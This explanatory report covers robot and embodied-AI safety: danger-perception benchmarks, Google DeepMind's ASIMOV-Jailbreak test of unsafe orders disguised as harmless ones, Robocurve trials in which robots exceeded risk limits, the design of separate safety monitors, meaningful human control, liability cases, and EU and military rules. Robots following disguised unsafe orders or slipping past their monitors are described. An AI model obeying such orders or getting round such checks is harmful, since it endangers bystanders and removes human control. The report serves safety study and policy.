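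*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark, with 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos based on American hospital injury reports. It also includes 164 images, each with a limit on what the robot can do, such as a maximum weight, and models must point only at objects within that limit. People supplied the correct answers.

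| Task | Result, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | 74% correct, top score |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct, top score |
| Point only at objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at describing a danger than at judging what to do about it. They also did worse with videos than with text, by 40 per cent for GPT-5 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury, it was off by about 0.75 seconds on average.

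Training a robotics model on only 200 additional examples made it violate the limits less often than any of the leading models.

Newer models score higher, though the figures come from their developer. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test that disguises unsafe orders as harmless ones. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that the new system resisted 99.5 per cent of these orders, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model from July. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent for what appears to be the same test. Neither article explains the difference. By the lower figures, about 18 of the 1,500 disguised orders would still have succeeded against the new system, compared with almost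 400 against the July model.

High scores on a developer's own test call for some caution. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) states that the company trained earlier models on questions like those in its ASIMOV data, so a good result may partly reflect practice with such questions.

Tests by Robocurve were less reassuring. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, robots exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of trials, and in 88 per cent when the researchers blurred the camera images. One trial involved bread and a doll representing a baby, and the instruction was to stab the object that wasn't the bread. This account is second-hand and omits how Robocurve set the acceptable level. But if the effect of blurring is real, smoke could make a robot's judgement much worse when a fire crew needs it.

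#### Why the monitor should be separate

Even the best of these scores is far from what engineers expect of a safety function. If a robot received one disguised order an hour and resisted 99.5 per cent of them, it would obey one about every 200 hours. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is rough, since most robots won't face an attack every hour, but better scores alone would not close the gap. A company would need about three million hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300 years for a single robot, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million hours. A software update could then invalidate the result. Engineers can instead examine a simple monitor part by part.

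Timing is another weakness. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the July model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby, but was off by 0.96 seconds on average when it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video. This error isn't a measurement of reaction time, but if a robot noticed an approaching person that late, the protective distance would grow from 1.3 to about 3.8 metres.

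The monitor also needs its own sensors. If a model and its monitor each miss 1 per cent of dangerous situations, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one situation in 10,000. But if they share a camera and smoke covers the lens, both may fail together, and the monitor adds almost no protection.

Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as a substitute for such safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes several layers of protection and says the feature that stops work when a person enters the area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends separate, hardware-specific low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. The model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, which would rule out the gas search.

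A model may not be available when the robot is alone. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so a robot that relied on it could not recognise unsafe orders after losing its connection. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind also offers a model that runs on the robot itself. But in tests by Jindal and colleagues, smaller, faster models of the kind that fit on a robot generally scored lower than large ones.

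A model can still detect dangers that a monitor has no rule for. A monitor that limits speed and force would let a robot gently place a can of flammable liquid on a hot stove, while a model might detect the risk. The two work best together if the model can slow or stop the robot but cannot loosen the monitor's limits. The monitor must also check the model's decisions to stop, because wrongly halting a robot in a fire doorway can put people in danger.

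## When does human oversight amount to control, and who is answerable?

Suppose a firefighter is supervising a robot at a printing works when the radio fails and her tablet freezes. The robot then follows limits that an engineer set months ago, but the firefighter is still officially its supervisor. If the robot stops in a doorway and traps a cleaner, an inquiry will probably question her first, although she could not have changed the outcome.

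A supervisor needs three things to control a robot's mistake: time to act, enough information to see the mistake, and the authority to overrule the robot. The Patriot crews in Iraq could hold fire but may have had only seconds to question what the screen showed. The firefighter has time but no information. In another invented case, she needs the incident commander's permission to recall the robot under her standing orders, and he is busy on another channel. She might then watch the robot approach an open shaft for half a minute without the authority to stop it.

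A supervisor who fails to act may still have had control. The Uber operator in Tempe could brake at any moment, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had time to prevent the crash.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, a problem he called the responsibility gap. People normally answer only for what they could foresee and influence. If a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.

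Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets, and the commander who launched it didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought someone must be answerable for deaths in war, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

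One reply is that people can be responsible for a choice they knowingly leave to something unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot then blame the coin. This reply works well for a commander who knows how unpredictable the weapon is, but less well for one whose supplier told him it was reliable.

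Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a fire chief may be responsible for what a robot does when its radio fails if the chief sent it in without asking what it would do in that case.

Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, replies that a robot isn't acting independently. It pursues goals that people gave it, under their supervision, so we should look for responsibility among the people it works with. That seems right for a search robot, but it leaves open which of those people should answer for a particular mistake.

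Lawmakers could also impose strict liability, under which a manufacturer, for example, may owe compensation even if it took every precaution. Compensation helps the victim, but it doesn't show that anyone did wrong. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if a law simply holds someone responsible who lacked these, convicting that person may be unfair and difficult.

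### Blame on the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that, in practice, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. In 2019 she named this role the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

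One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts still focused on the operators' errors. Her cases show how blame can shift to an operator, though a few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens.

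Her observation points to a risk in naming a supervisor for every robot a fire service uses. Doing so would ensure that someone answers for a mistake, but the service could also find it convenient to blame that person for a poor radio or a badly chosen fallback.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of control people should keep over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They argue that a person in the loop is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

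Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. The test is what the system would have done in a different situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that told wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A gas-detecting robot could have the same defect if it reported a room as safe because its sensor had stopped responding. The report would be correct if the room had no gas, but the robot would have given the same report if the room were full of it.

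The robot must also respond when people's reasons change. If the cleaner gets out by herself, the crew has less reason to hurry and may want the robot to slow down. But the relevant reasons don't have to be the supervisor's. If the robot refuses her order to block a fire exit, it can still be under human control, because it may be following a rule that the fire service made for good reasons.

Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Even if everyone means well, the condition fails because no one person meets both requirements.

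This could easily happen at the printing works. The robot's engineer may know that the gas sensor needs 30 seconds to recover after a high reading, but assume the crew will allow for it. The supervisor may accept responsibility for declaring rooms safe without knowing about the delay.

| Situation at the printing works | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The link works, and the supervisor knows the robot's limits | Met if the robot's sensors work and it follows her changes of plan | Met |
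| The link fails, and the robot follows a fallback that the crew chose | Met for reasons the crew foresaw, but not for new ones | Met |
| The link fails on a borrowed robot whose fallback nobody on the crew knows | Depends on whether the engineer foresaw this kind of search | Not met, unless someone at the supplier or lender understands the robot and accepts responsibility |
| The link works, but the supervisor approves everything | Doubtful, because her approval no longer depends on the facts | Doubtful, because she may not understand what she approves |

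So the crew can keep meaningful control of a robot it cannot reach, at least for a short time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control doesn't require a person to be close to the action in space or time. In the second row, the crew made the important decision before the search. In the fourth row, a person is present throughout but may control almost nothing.

The conditions also give people duties before a mission. An operator should check whether the system will let her do what she ought to do, and its designers should make that check reasonably easy. A fire service can also reduce the demands on the robot by changing its surroundings, for example by putting a barrier around the shaft so that the robot doesn't have to recognise the danger.

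### Is the idea too vague to measure?

*Tracking* depends on which reasons are relevant, whose they are, and how reliably the system has to respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the answers vary with context. They expect a robot in healthcare to respond more closely to a person's distress than one in a shop, but they don't set a threshold, so two inspectors could accept the theory and still disagree about whether the same robot meets its conditions.

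Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the idea and tries to resolve it. A case in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original paper shows the ambiguity. A commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say this meets both conditions for control, because the weapon does what the commander wants (tracking) and he is plainly responsible. But if the relevant reasons include the laws of war, tracking has failed. Their answer makes sense if control only has to identify who is in charge. It is less useful to a regulator who hopes that requiring control will prevent unlawful attacks.

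Measurement is difficult too, because nobody can test a robot in every situation it might meet, and a supervisor's signature doesn't prove that she understands it. But a fire service could measure part of her control in drills by making the robot fail and recording whether she prevents the harm. Suppose, in an invented drill, the link works in 90 per cent of failures. When it works, she notices 70 per cent of them. She judges 80 per cent of those correctly, and acts in time in 60 per cent of the cases she has judged correctly:

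0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30

The supervisor is on duty for every failure but prevents only about 30 per cent of them. A perfect radio would raise this to about 34 per cent. Slowing the robot enough for her to act in time in 95 per cent of cases would raise it to about 48 per cent, so the service should do that first. The drill would reveal a supervisor who is in charge only in name, but it wouldn't measure whether she accepts responsibility or whether the robot serves the right purposes.

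### What happened in court

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

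This largely fits Elish's observation. The NTSB had also found fault with Uber, but only the person in the car was convicted of a crime. No court ruled on whether Uber had committed one, because the prosecutor decided not to charge the company. Uber still faced some consequences, as it reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

A civil jury in Florida divided the fault in a different case. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo in April 2019 using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his dropped phone while travelling at 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

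In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, the driver, 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Another $200 million in punitive damages brought Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, the victims' side argued that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

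The two cases differ too much for their outcomes to show that courts have become stricter with companies. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury can divide fault between several parties on weaker evidence. The Tempe operator was also an employee whose job was to watch the road, while McGee was a customer. If the Florida verdict stands, it will show that a manufacturer can still be at fault when the driver was careless. A fire service that misled its supervisors about a robot might face a similar argument, though the law on public services varies from place to place.

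### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene, not merely be present. Under Article 14, providers must design the system for effective oversight. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

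It is less certain whether these duties will work. Participants in the drone-strike simulation mostly deferred to the robot despite a warning that it could make mistakes, so awareness of automation bias may not protect a supervisor from it. A stop button could also be useless in a cellar if the provider doesn't test it in the conditions where people will use it.

The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as certain systems in employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety laws. A search robot isn't automatically high-risk, so a fire service would have to check how the Act classifies its system.

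The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about mobile robots. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that remotely gives a person a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warns of dangers that require intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely, restart it, or move it to a safe position.

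The regulation also requires that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. On a strict reading, the robot at the printing works would have to stop when the radio failed, even in a doorway. A manufacturer might argue that driving back to the last point of contact is part of reaching a safe position. The fire service should settle this question with its supplier before buying a new robot, because a fallback that makes sense in a gas leak may not comply with the regulation.

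### What the rules for weapons require

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the US, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself, because the directive doesn't require manual control or a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

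So the directive, much like the tracing condition, depends on an informed decision before the weapon attacks. It doesn't require a person to be present during the attack. Commanders and operators must understand how the weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions, and according to the primer, its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand.

The directive's requirement that people be able to act later is weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) distinguishes weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an attack from weapons that need no further intervention once activated. According to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which a second editor had yet to check, the directive requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. That would be hard to guarantee where an enemy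 jams communications, one of the places where armed forces would most want such a weapon.

The policy is also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September 2026. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This comes closer to requiring that a person be able to act, but it doesn't specify how quickly.

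Other evidence suggests such monitoring may be limited in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects about the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is.

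US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI does begin to start actions, people would move from approving them to watching for mistakes, a task that laboratory studies show people often do badly.

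#### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, as Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports.

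In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called on the convention's members to use a conference in Geneva that November to agree on a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The members instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Over 100 states supported a treaty, but the convention's members decide by consensus. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the negotiations and that the US also opposed binding rules.

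States also disagree about what new rules should contain. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons might be easier to enforce, because inspectors could test a weapon's behaviour more directly than how well someone controls it.

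The talks have so far created no new duty for a person to be present or able to intervene. Existing humanitarian law applies, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. According to Prompt Media's summary, the UN holds that states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the campaigners also warn that operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically, and existing law sets no minimum time or amount of information an operator must have before approving an attack.
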